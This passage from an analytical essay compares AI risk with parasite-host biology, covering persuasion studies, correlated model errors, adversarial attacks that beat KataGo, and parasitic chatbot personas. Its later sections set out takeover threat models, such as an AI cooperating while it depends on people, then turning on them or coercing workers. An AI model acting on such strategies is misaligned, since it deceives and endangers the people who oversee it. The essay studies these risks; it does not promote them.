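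AI can also change people's minds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where there was a difference. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, whereas tailoring its arguments to the individual helped much less. The most persuasive models filled their arguments with information, and more of it was false.

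In the larger study, persuasion depended less on a detailed model of each person than on a ready supply of plausible claims. This makes mass persuasion easier, since an AI would not need detailed information about everyone. But the participants had short conversations about political issues, often with little reason to resist. Persuading people to give up their means of survival would be far harder, particularly if they knew who was asking.

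### How well people can read AI

People can record every number inside a language model while it works, change some of them and see what happens, which no doctor can do with a human mind. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it had often chosen the rhyme before it began the second line. In one poem, they could see that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". When they suppressed that word inside the model, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

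The same research found that a model's own account of its thinking can be wrong. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the 1. But inside the model, one process had estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. People therefore cannot rely on asking an AI what it is planning, even if it is not trying to deceive them.

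Working out how a model plans a couplet is much easier than working out its strategy. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts could take hours. A superintelligence might make millions of decisions in that time. Other AI systems could do much of this analysis, but people would then have to trust those systems.

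Developers have another advantage as long as they hold a copy of the AI. They can put it in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and compare what it does. Nobody can do this with a human general, whose memory of the first test would affect the second. If a dangerous AI escaped, people might still learn how it tended to plan by questioning the copy it left behind. The copy would become a poorer guide each time the escaped AI retrained itself.

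## Diversity, identical copies and shared weaknesses

If people found a weakness in the copy that an escaped AI had left behind, every copy that had not yet changed would share it. Uniform crops have the same problem, because a parasite that can infect one plant can infect the whole field.

### Why uniform populations suffer worse epidemics

A parasite spreads only if each infected host infects more than one other on average. Suppose each infects three others in a population where every host is susceptible. In a standard epidemic model, the parasite eventually infects about 94 per cent of the population. If the population instead has four equally common types of host and the parasite can infect only one type, three-quarters of the hosts it reaches are resistant. Each infected host then infects only 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak dies out.

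A uniform population might happen to consist entirely of a resistant type. If the parasite were equally likely to match any of the four types, a uniform population would escape three times out of four. In the fourth case nearly every host would catch the disease, so the average would be nearly a quarter of hosts, compared with almost none in the mixed population.

In 1970, southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop. About 85 per cent of the crop carried a trait that made the male flowers sterile. Breeders used this trait because producing hybrid seed requires stopping one parent plant from pollinating itself, which used to mean removing its male flowers by hand. The gene responsible for the trait also made the plants very sensitive to a toxin from one strain of the fungus that causes the blight. The maize varieties differed in many other genes, but those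 differences did not help because nearly all the plants shared this one.

Diversity generally protects hosts from parasites. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 2,004 measurements from 102 studies. They found a protective effect overall, but its strength differed significantly between kinds of host and kinds of study. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* covers 211 measurements from 48 studies, mostly of animals. On average, parasites did 0.29 standard deviations worse in more diverse populations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.57), so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to moderate.

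The four-type example also predicts that diverse populations should have more consistent results, because they avoid both the lucky escapes and the disasters. The same analysis found no significant difference in variability, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Real parasites also vary and evolve, so they can sometimes infect several types of host. The self-fertilising worms that died out while their bacteria evolved are an extreme example of the danger of uniformity.

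### What AI systems share

A million copies of one AI model lack the safety that many independent human communities would have. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of withstanding an attack that reaches every copy, the chance that at least one copy survives is still about 1 per cent.

Copies of a model have different instructions and records of past work, and language models choose their words partly at random, so a trick may work on some copies and fail on others. But all copies share any weakness in the model's parameters.

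An AI population could protect itself by using several different models, but this would help less if the models had the same faults, and there is evidence that they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta did so 97 per cent of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so 99.87 per cent of the time, and both were wrong on about 22 per cent of all the questions. More accurate models also tended to have more errors in common, so AI systems may become more alike as they improve.

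Models are less useful as checks on one another when they make the same errors. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 99.6 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 real models, which was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. When models got a question wrong, 87 per cent of them on average chose the same wrong answer. People who relied on several allied AI systems to catch each other's mistakes could have the same problem.

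Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Voting could not reveal which one, but an AI population could survive an attack if just one model withstood it, even if nobody knew in advance which one would. A varied population might therefore be hard to destroy even if its members were poor at correcting one another.

Exam results are only an indirect measure of how vulnerable models are to attack. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. Each question had ten possible answers, so if the models had guessed at random, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same one. But models sometimes agreed because the official answer was wrong, and in those cases their agreement doesn't show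 a shared weakness.

### Repairing every copy at once

After the 1970 blight, American seed companies went back to ordinary maize and to removing its male flowers by hand. They had to grow new seed, and farmers had to plant it. An AI developer can repair one copy of a model and send the new version to every data centre within minutes. No host species can copy a repair to all its members in this way, and even vaccination requires a dose for every person.

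If people used a weakness in a hostile AI to attack one copy at a time, a central repair might reach the other copies after the first few losses. They would do better to keep the weakness secret until they could attack all the copies at once, but then they would have had little chance to test the attack.

A repair works only if somebody notices the problem, knows how to fix it and can reach the affected copies. Developers cannot force an update on people who have downloaded an open-weight model. A hostile AI that had hidden copies of itself in many places would have to contact those copies to repair them, and the messages might reveal their locations.

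The system that delivers repairs can also become a shared weakness. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending them a faulty update. People who gained control of a hostile AI's update system might disable all its copies in the same way, and a hostile AI might do this to the AI systems that people relied on for defence.

### What people share

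People are much more varied than copies of an AI model. About 1 per cent of people of northern European descent have two copies of a gene variant that protects them from most strains of HIV, and which became common long before HIV reached people. Cultures also differ in diet, language and whom people trust, so a germ or a piece of propaganda that worked on most people would probably fail on some.

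Yet people, like the maize, can differ in most respects and still share a critical weakness. Everybody dies within minutes without oxygen, within days without water and within a few months without food. Wheat, rice and maize supply roughly half of the calories people eat. Most cities depend on electricity to pump water and keep medicines cold, and on communications to organise repairs when the power fails.

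No genetic variant removes the need for food or air. People can vary how they meet some of their needs, as self-sufficient communities do, but this would not protect them from an attack on the atmosphere.

AI systems also share a need for electricity and chips, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A software update cannot replace a destroyed factory the way it can repair a flaw in a model.

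### How researchers found a weakness in KataGo

Amateurs learned to beat superhuman Go programs, the clearest case of a superhuman but fixed AI losing to weaker players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and they capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program then searches possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

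Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to its parameters. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

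The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against the repaired program. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and it often recognised the danger only one move before the capture. The attack became less reliable as KataGo searched more, but it continued to win most games:

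| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo was much stronger than the best human players. With ten million, it would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker beat KataGo after using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. It was still a poor Go player by ordinary standards, and amateurs could beat it.

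Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. The attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without practising against either. These rates are low, but such a weak player should have won almost no games. People adapted the method more successfully and used it to beat these programs and others, including Tencent's FineArt. These wins are more direct evidence than exam results that separately built AI systems can share an exploitable weakness.

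### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attacker stopped winning, and lost all 50 games in one test with only light search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against a newer KataGo network with 4,096 visits, still using a ring but in a slightly different form.

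In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the developer, who writes online as lightvector, explained that the new network had improved mainly at recognising rings close to capture. An attacker who set the trap earlier could probably still win. According to another post in the same discussion, an amateur well below expert level had also exploited the weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, with much more practice on ring positions than before. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and trained a new program from scratch. They then trained new attackers against each:

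| Defended program | Kind of attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
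| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gave away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented the recapture. In February 2024 the developer added examples of the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training, but another ring attack beat the May version in more than half of their games.

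The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by FAR AI, reports that the ring attack on the December network won 27 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness persisted because rings come in an enormous number of forms and seldom appear when KataGo plays itself. They can differ in size, in the empty points they enclose and in whether the stones inside them can survive. KataGo therefore gets little practice with them, and what it learns about one kind does not carry over well to others, whereas people see at once that the positions are alike.

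Tseng and colleagues also think that self-play may cause the weakness, because playing only against copies of itself does little to make a program explore unusual positions. The uniformity that makes copies share a weakness may therefore also make it harder to find during training. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents.

KataGo needed little computing to learn to resist any one known attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The attackers still had the advantage, because they had to find only one variation that worked, while KataGo had to resist every possible one. Some attackers needed less than a tenth of the computing that had gone into the program they beat.

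### An opponent that did not respond

The attackers trained against an opponent that did not adapt to them, and they could query KataGo's network about any position. People might have neither advantage against a superintelligence. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo changed between rounds, but each attacker still trained against a frozen copy. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is looking for a weakness, but they did not test any.

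People without access to a superintelligence might practise on a similar AI. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop a method against a program that is free to download and then use it on one that is not. Pelrine's success suggests that a person could adapt the method to the second program. But a superintelligence that lost the first encounter could repair its other copies or prevent a second encounter.

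The experiments concern KataGo networks from 2022 to 2024. In July 2026 the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo became the first person to win a series against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* explains that people can no longer compete with the best Go programs on equal terms. Shin therefore began each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported during the match.

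Shin lost the first game badly and changed his approach. He opened the second with a long, well-studied sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game by four and a half points by protecting a head start, whereas Pelrine had exploited a blind spot. Shin won the deciding game two days later. In a conflict with people, a superintelligence would not have to give them a head start or stop thinking while they planned.

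### Programs that evolve against one another

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied an arms race in which the opponents kept changing. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer, typically with 8,000 memory cells. The warriors take turns carrying out one instruction each. Instructions and data share memory, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code and make it crash. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for opponents before attacking.

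A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. In each round, the system ran battles to find a new warrior that did well against the champions of all earlier rounds. It scored warriors on how long they survived and how few opponents survived with them. It also sorted them by how many processes they ran and how much memory they used, and kept the best warrior of each kind. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting and kept only the best warrior overall, the search produced weaker champions, especially in later rounds. A weak warrior of an unusual kind could be a useful starting point for a better one.

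The team first ran the process for a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these warriors, 96.3 per cent lost to or drew with at least one of the resulting specialists. But each specialist had adapted to only one opponent, and on average a specialist could beat or draw with just 27.9 per cent of the human warriors.

They then ran 96 arms races of many rounds, each with a different human warrior as the first opponent, and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. The champions became better all-round fighters as the rounds went on, although the system had never trained them for that test. One champion beat or drew with about 85 per cent of the human warriors. Cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A were 77 per cent less common when each new warrior had to face the champions of up to ten earlier rounds instead of only the last one.

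Pessimists could use these results to answer the Go experiments, since an AI trained against a long and varied series of opponents might not have blind spots as glaring as KataGo's. However, Kumar and colleagues tested the warriors against a fixed collection of human programs. They did not train a new attacker to find a weakness in one particular champion, which is how researchers beat KataGo. KataGo would also have looked very robust in a test against human players who had never heard of the ring attack.

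Champions from separate arms races also came to behave more alike, doing well and badly against the same opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which insects and mammals evolved eyes independently. If separately developed AI systems converged in the same way, one defence might work against many of them. In Core War, however, the tendency was weak. It was visible only across many runs, and the team estimates that the warriors would need an exponential number of rounds to converge completely.

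## Whether a parasite can afford to destroy its host

Boudry expects people to survive a conflict with feral AI partly because parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. When parasites become milder, it is because the deadliest strains killed their hosts too quickly to spread as well as the others. The usual explanation, that a parasite cannot live without hosts, does not account for this, since a virus cannot limit the harm it does for the sake of its descendants.

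### The trade-off between harm and spread

Biologists measure a parasite's success by its basic reproductive number, R₀, the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when no others have caught the disease yet. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, explain the simplest version:

R₀ = βS/(μ + ν + γ)

Here β is the transmission rate and S the density of hosts that can catch the parasite, so βS is the number of new infections one infected host causes per day. An infection ends when the host dies of causes other than the parasite (at rate μ), dies of the parasite (ν, the virulence) or recovers (γ). An infection that lasts longer spreads to more hosts.

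If virulence had no other effect, the mildest strain would always spread best. But a parasite usually has to multiply in order to spread, and multiplying harms the host, so β tends to rise with ν. Suppose infected hosts recover or die of other causes at a rate of 4 per cent a day, and the number of new infections per day is the square root of ν:

| Virulence (ν, per day) | New infections per day | Average length of infection | R₀ | Infected hosts that the parasite kills |
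|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 days | 2.0 | 20% |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 12.5 days | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 5 days | 2.0 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 day | 0.96 | 96% |

The strain that spreads best still kills half the hosts it infects. That result also depends on transmission levelling off as virulence rises. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* notes that if transmission instead rises in direct proportion to virulence, parasites evolve to be as deadly as possible.

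The formula shows a second protection for hosts, which may matter more to their survival as a species. R₀ is proportional to S, so the parasite spreads less as hosts become scarcer. The best strain in the table would start to decline once the density of susceptible hosts fell below 40 per cent of its original level. A parasite that depends on frequent contact between hosts will usually die out before the hosts do.

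Neither protection works if the parasite does not need living hosts. If each infection left spores in the soil that stayed infectious for 25 days, whether or not the host survived, killing the host sooner would not shorten the infectious period, and the deadliest strain in the table would spread best. Biologists call a version of this idea the Curse of the Pharaoh, after the legend that opening Tutankhamun's tomb killed Lord Carnarvon. Cressler and colleagues report that most mathematical models support it. Among 16 parasites of the human respiratory tract, those that survived longer outside the body also tended to kill more of the people they infected. The relationship was reversed among 16 viruses that infect *E. coli*.

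Direct evidence for this well-known trade-off is limited. Cressler and colleagues found that few experiments had measured the death, transmission and recovery rates in the formula. The evidence is stronger for parasites that pass from parent to offspring, which need their hosts to live long enough to reproduce. In several experiments, these parasites evolved to be milder when researchers made them rely more on parent-to-offspring transmission.

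### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known example of a parasite becoming milder is myxoma virus, which scientists released in Australia to kill rabbits. European settlers had brought the rabbits, which ruined crops and pasture. The virus causes only a harmless skin tumour in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit. In 1950 scientists infected wild rabbits with it at five sites in the Murray Valley. According to Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, the virus seemed to die out, then reappeared that December and spread across south-eastern Australia. It killed up to 99.8 per cent of the European rabbits it infected, and in some places 99 to 100 per cent of the rabbits disappeared.

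Milder but still highly lethal strains soon replaced the original myxoma virus, which usually killed a rabbit within 13 days. Mosquitoes carry the virus from the skin of one rabbit to another. The strains that dominated for the next 30 years killed 70 to 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits, but took 17 to 29 days, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick them up. The mildest strains also spread poorly because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled them. This is roughly what the trade-off predicts.

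The rabbits evolved as well. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young rabbits after successive outbreaks and infected them with the same strain each time. The share that died fell from 90 to 26 per cent in seven years, or about seven rabbit generations. Rabbits in Europe also became more resistant after a French landowner released another strain in 1952. Britain lost an estimated 99 per cent of its wild rabbits, and resistance emerged there more slowly.

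The virus later became more dangerous again. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) infected ordinary laboratory rabbits with five viruses from 2012. Three of the viruses left every rabbit dead, or so ill that the researchers put it down, 9 to 13 days after infection. The rabbits had few of the usual skin lumps, but their immune systems collapsed and bacteria spread through their organs. Kerr and colleagues think the virus had adapted to resistant wild rabbits, as in an arms race, but they caution that its virulence can't be compared directly with that of the early strains because it now kills in a different way.

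Rabbits survived a disease that at first killed nearly every animal it infected, which gives some grounds for optimism, but they breed much faster than humans. Rabbits can produce four or five litters a year, while seven human generations would take about two centuries. Rabbit numbers also had not recovered by the early 1990s, when Australia's farming areas had perhaps 5 per cent as many rabbits as before the virus and its drier rangelands perhaps 25 per cent.

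The virus became milder because it needed living rabbits, but the people who released it never had a reason to spare them. They ran campaigns to inoculate rabbits with the virus during the second season, later introduced fleas to help it spread, and released a more virulent strain, which the milder local strains outcompeted. A superintelligence that used a contagious germ as a weapon might see the germ weaken in the same way, but could then release a different one. Weapons that do not reproduce, such as poisons or drones, would not evolve to be milder.

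The two main optimist arguments are hard to combine, because one treats people as the fast-adapting germ and the other treats them as the host that a parasitic AI depends on, and people probably can't be both.

### When disease does cause extinction

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which infects amphibians, shows how much harm a disease can do to its hosts. It came from the Korean peninsula, and the amphibian trade spread it around the world over the past century. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that it has contributed to the decline of at least 500 species and the extinction of 90 of them. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, put the number of extinctions at more than 70 and note that some surviving species show signs of recovery.

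Chytrid can kill off a frog species because it does not depend on that species. Tadpoles and other amphibian species carry it without becoming very ill, and it also spreads through water as free-swimming spores. As a vulnerable species becomes rarer, its members keep catching the fungus from these sources, so the fall in S no longer protects them. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome in North American bats survives in the caves where they hibernate, and it has wiped out some regional populations.

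Small populations are also at greater risk, since a few chance deaths can kill off the survivors of a disease. Two species of rat lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. Ships' rats arrived in 1899, and within about ten years both native species were extinct. Museum specimens of the native rats contain DNA from a blood parasite common in ships' rats, but only in those collected after the ships' rats arrived.

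Finally, some diseases spread just as well when hosts are scarce. Sexually transmitted infections can do this because animals keep seeking mates. Tasmanian devils pass a contagious facial cancer to one another by biting, often during mating. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006) warned that the cancer might therefore wipe them out, even though it infects no other species. Devils have since evolved rapidly in genes related to resistance.

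According to that 2006 article, no parasite confined to a single host species was known to have driven that species to complete extinction. Disease also seems to be a minor cause of extinction. McCallum and colleagues cite a review that attributed only 31 of 833 extinctions to it, though they think such counts miss many cases because the evidence often disappears with the species. Boudry's claim is roughly right about parasites with only one host species, but not about parasites that can live elsewhere. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether AI could keep running without people.

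### AI personas that spread through users

Some chatbot behaviour already depends on people to spread. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot. Such reports surged in April 2025, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbots took on similar personas with a quasi-religious interest in spirals. Many users then posted "seeds", prompts that could bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on a later model, and about half the attempts produced such a persona. Users also made "spores", files that could recreate one particular persona.

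Lopez considers most of these relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but thinks many were fairly harmless and psychosis was uncommon. Accounts that post constantly on Reddit are a poor sample, because people who simply enjoy or abandon such a persona rarely post about it.

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) asks what the study of parasites would predict about these personas. It treats the underlying pattern of text and ideas as the parasite, and the persona as a symptom. A friendly persona could therefore still belong to a pattern that spreads at its users' expense. The essay expects harm to depend on how the pattern spreads:

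| Route | Biological counterpart | Predicted harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with one user | Direct contact | Low, because the user has to keep coming back |
| A user who promotes the persona online | Transmission by a carrier, such as a mosquito | Higher, because the user only has to stay well enough to post |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | Survival outside the host | Highest, because the user is no longer needed after posting the text |
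| Messages between AI systems | Direct contact between AI systems | Unclear, but harming people would no longer slow the spread |

Models generally predict that survival outside the host favours greater harm, but Cressler and colleagues report that the simple prediction about carriers does not hold in general. The first route has a different problem, because a persona that keeps one user for months has not reproduced unless it has also produced another copy.

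*Persona Parasitology* also predicts that distinct strains will form, each suited to one route, and that if developers suppress the personas, versions that are harder to detect will appear within months. If the personas still looked alike by late 2026, the paper's test date, or if individual personas often used several routes, that would count against the theory. New varieties would be weaker evidence for it, because developers replace their models every few months, which could change the personas without any selection.

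The essay lists other differences from biology. Ideas can mix far more freely than genes, so a strain may not stay distinct for long. A language model can reason about what to try next. Developers control models' training and memory, so they can change the conditions in which personas spread.

### What AI still needs from people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself after every human had died. Cotra explained in January 2026 that this matters to forecasts of extinction because an AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would itself stop running once the power stations or chips failed.

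Present AI is far from self-sufficient. People mine quartz, refine it into silicon, run the factories that etch chips, and build and repair data centres. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the American electricians' union wants to add more than 100,000 electricians to the trade for AI data centres. AI also relies on institutions such as power companies, banks, courts and international trade to keep these people working together. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

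Even if that guess is right, humanity has less protection than it may seem. Twenty million workers would be one person in 400. The AI would need more people than that, because those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers, but it could still kill or abandon most of humanity without losing the people it depended on. Cotra notes that an AI might also take control while it still needed human workers. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He hopes people would refuse to accept this.

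Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how long the dependence will last. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, gives a median estimate of 50 years, and sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's case rests on how slowly physical technology spreads. Robot hands are still much clumsier than human ones, and a machine that needs repair every week cannot replace a worker. Companies may automate 99 per cent of a job and still need a person on site for the rest. A lot of knowledge also exists only in workers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

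Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies, and that AI is improving quickly. Companies have strong financial reasons to train AI on the skills of chip workers, and a capable enough AI could learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. It might also do without robots by designing tiny machines that copy themselves, somewhat as bacteria do.

Each side can cite recent figures. More than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 (Yu, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, 2026). Shipments have quadrupled this year, but most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms (Sellers, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, 2026). If about 45,000 shipped in 2026 and the number quadrupled every year, annual shipments would pass ten million in 2030. If it only doubled, they would pass ten million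 in 2034. Neither date would matter much if the robots still could not do the work. About five million robots of other kinds already work in factories (Euronews, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*, 2026).

### How automation ends the restraint

Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, describes three stages by which an industry stops needing people. It reaches adequacy when machines could keep producing something without people, however badly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner can only make a strong program play worse.

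These stages also show how people would lose their bargaining power in the industries that produce and power AI. Before adequacy, an AI that destroyed humanity would eventually stop running. After adequacy, it could survive but would lose most of its output, so it would still have a good reason to keep people alive and working. At supremacy, that reason would be gone. Automated factories would then play the same role as the frogs that tolerate chytrid fungus, which keep the parasite going while the vulnerable species disappears.

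An AI might not have to wait until every industry could run without humans. Some people argue that it could run on existing chips and solar panels while it built its own factories. Others reply that today's robots would break down within weeks or months without a constant supply of parts. An AI that was wrong about this could destroy both humanity and itself.

An AI's need for people would restrain it less reliably than a parasite's need for its host, because an AI can plan ahead. A virus that needs living rabbits cannot prepare to do without them, but an AI could cooperate with people while it needed them, encourage them to automate its supply chain, and then turn on them.

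An AI's restraint could also weaken well before it becomes fully independent of people. Cotra points out that once an AI needed only thousands of people, it might get enough by coercing them or recruiting willing defectors. She wants researchers to map everything that goes into producing AI, estimate how many people it still needs and track that number over time.

### The Red King effect

As long as AI needs people, the two sides have something to bargain over, and the side that adapts more slowly can have an advantage. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, explain why the slower-evolving of two species is likely to gain more from a relationship that helps both. Slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species" and so commits it to its demands.

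A small example shows how this happens. Members of two species meet in pairs, and each is either generous or selfish. The table gives the points that an individual earns:

| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Generous individual | 3 | 2 |
| Selfish individual | 4 | 0 |

A selfish individual scores more than a generous one if more than two-thirds of the other species are generous. Otherwise the generous individual scores more, because two selfish partners get nothing. Suppose half of each species starts out generous. Generosity then spreads in both, but the fast species passes two-thirds while the slow one has hardly changed. Selfishness now scores higher in the slow species, so it spreads there, and the fast species does best by staying generous. Eventually every member of the slow species is selfish and gets 4 points, while every member of the fast species gets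 2.

The slow species does not always win. If 90 per cent of both species were generous at first, selfishness would spread in both. The fast species would drop below two-thirds generous first, and the slow one would end up generous. If every starting mixture were equally likely and the fast species adapted almost instantly, the slow species would win two-thirds of the time.

The outcome also depends on the payoffs. If a selfish individual earned 5 points with a generous partner, and the partner earned only 1, the threshold would fall from two-thirds to one-third and the fast species would win two-thirds of the time. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found such reversals in a model with larger groups. The faster species did better when cooperation earned no extra reward, but the slower species did better once that reward was large enough.

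The effect depends on mutual benefit. If one side in a negotiation refuses to compromise, the other may do best by giving in, because both would be worse off without a deal. In a war, each side gains from the other's losses, so an attacker who meets a wall does best by finding a way round it. Being slow is then a handicap, as it was in the model of Veller and colleagues.

People might benefit from this kind of slowness when negotiating with an AI that needed them. A treaty or constitution that takes years to change could make their refusal more believable. But a superintelligence, unlike the fast species in the example, could hold out too. Automation would also mean that the AI lost nothing if negotiations failed. If it could get 3 points without people, it would have no reason to accept 2.

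### Whether people and AI would settle into coexistence

Some optimists expect AI to coexist with people even after it stops needing them. They point out that most species neither destroy nor enslave one another. People protect bees, which pollinate crops, but they avoid jellyfish and ignore most plankton. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as to kill them. Destroying an enemy that fights back also gets harder as the survivors hide and adapt.

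These arguments show that a powerful AI would not necessarily attack, but they show less convincingly that it probably wouldn't. Most pairs of species hardly affect each other, so counting them is little help in predicting what happens between two parties that both want land and electricity. Large mammals that competed with people, or were good to eat, fared much worse than plankton. Indifference can be deadly too, as it has been for many rainforest species whose habitat people cleared for farming.

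Greater ability makes both peace and war easier, but the balance between them can still change. An AI has a practical reason to tolerate people if their help is worth more than the resources they use and the danger they pose. Automation reduces the value of their help. The danger might also fall, since people could do less to hurt a very powerful AI, although they might still build a rival to it. The resources would matter more if the AI kept expanding. An AI that wanted little would have the least reason to disturb anyone, but that would depend on its goals rather than on any general rule about parasites and hosts.

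A peaceful relationship can also end when conditions change. Saiga antelopes in central Asia usually carry the bacterium *Pasteurella multocida* without becoming ill, but in unusually warm and humid weather it has killed up to 60 per cent of the species, as McCallum and colleagues describe. Decades of peace with an AI that needed people would likewise be weak evidence of how it would treat them after it had automated its supply chain.

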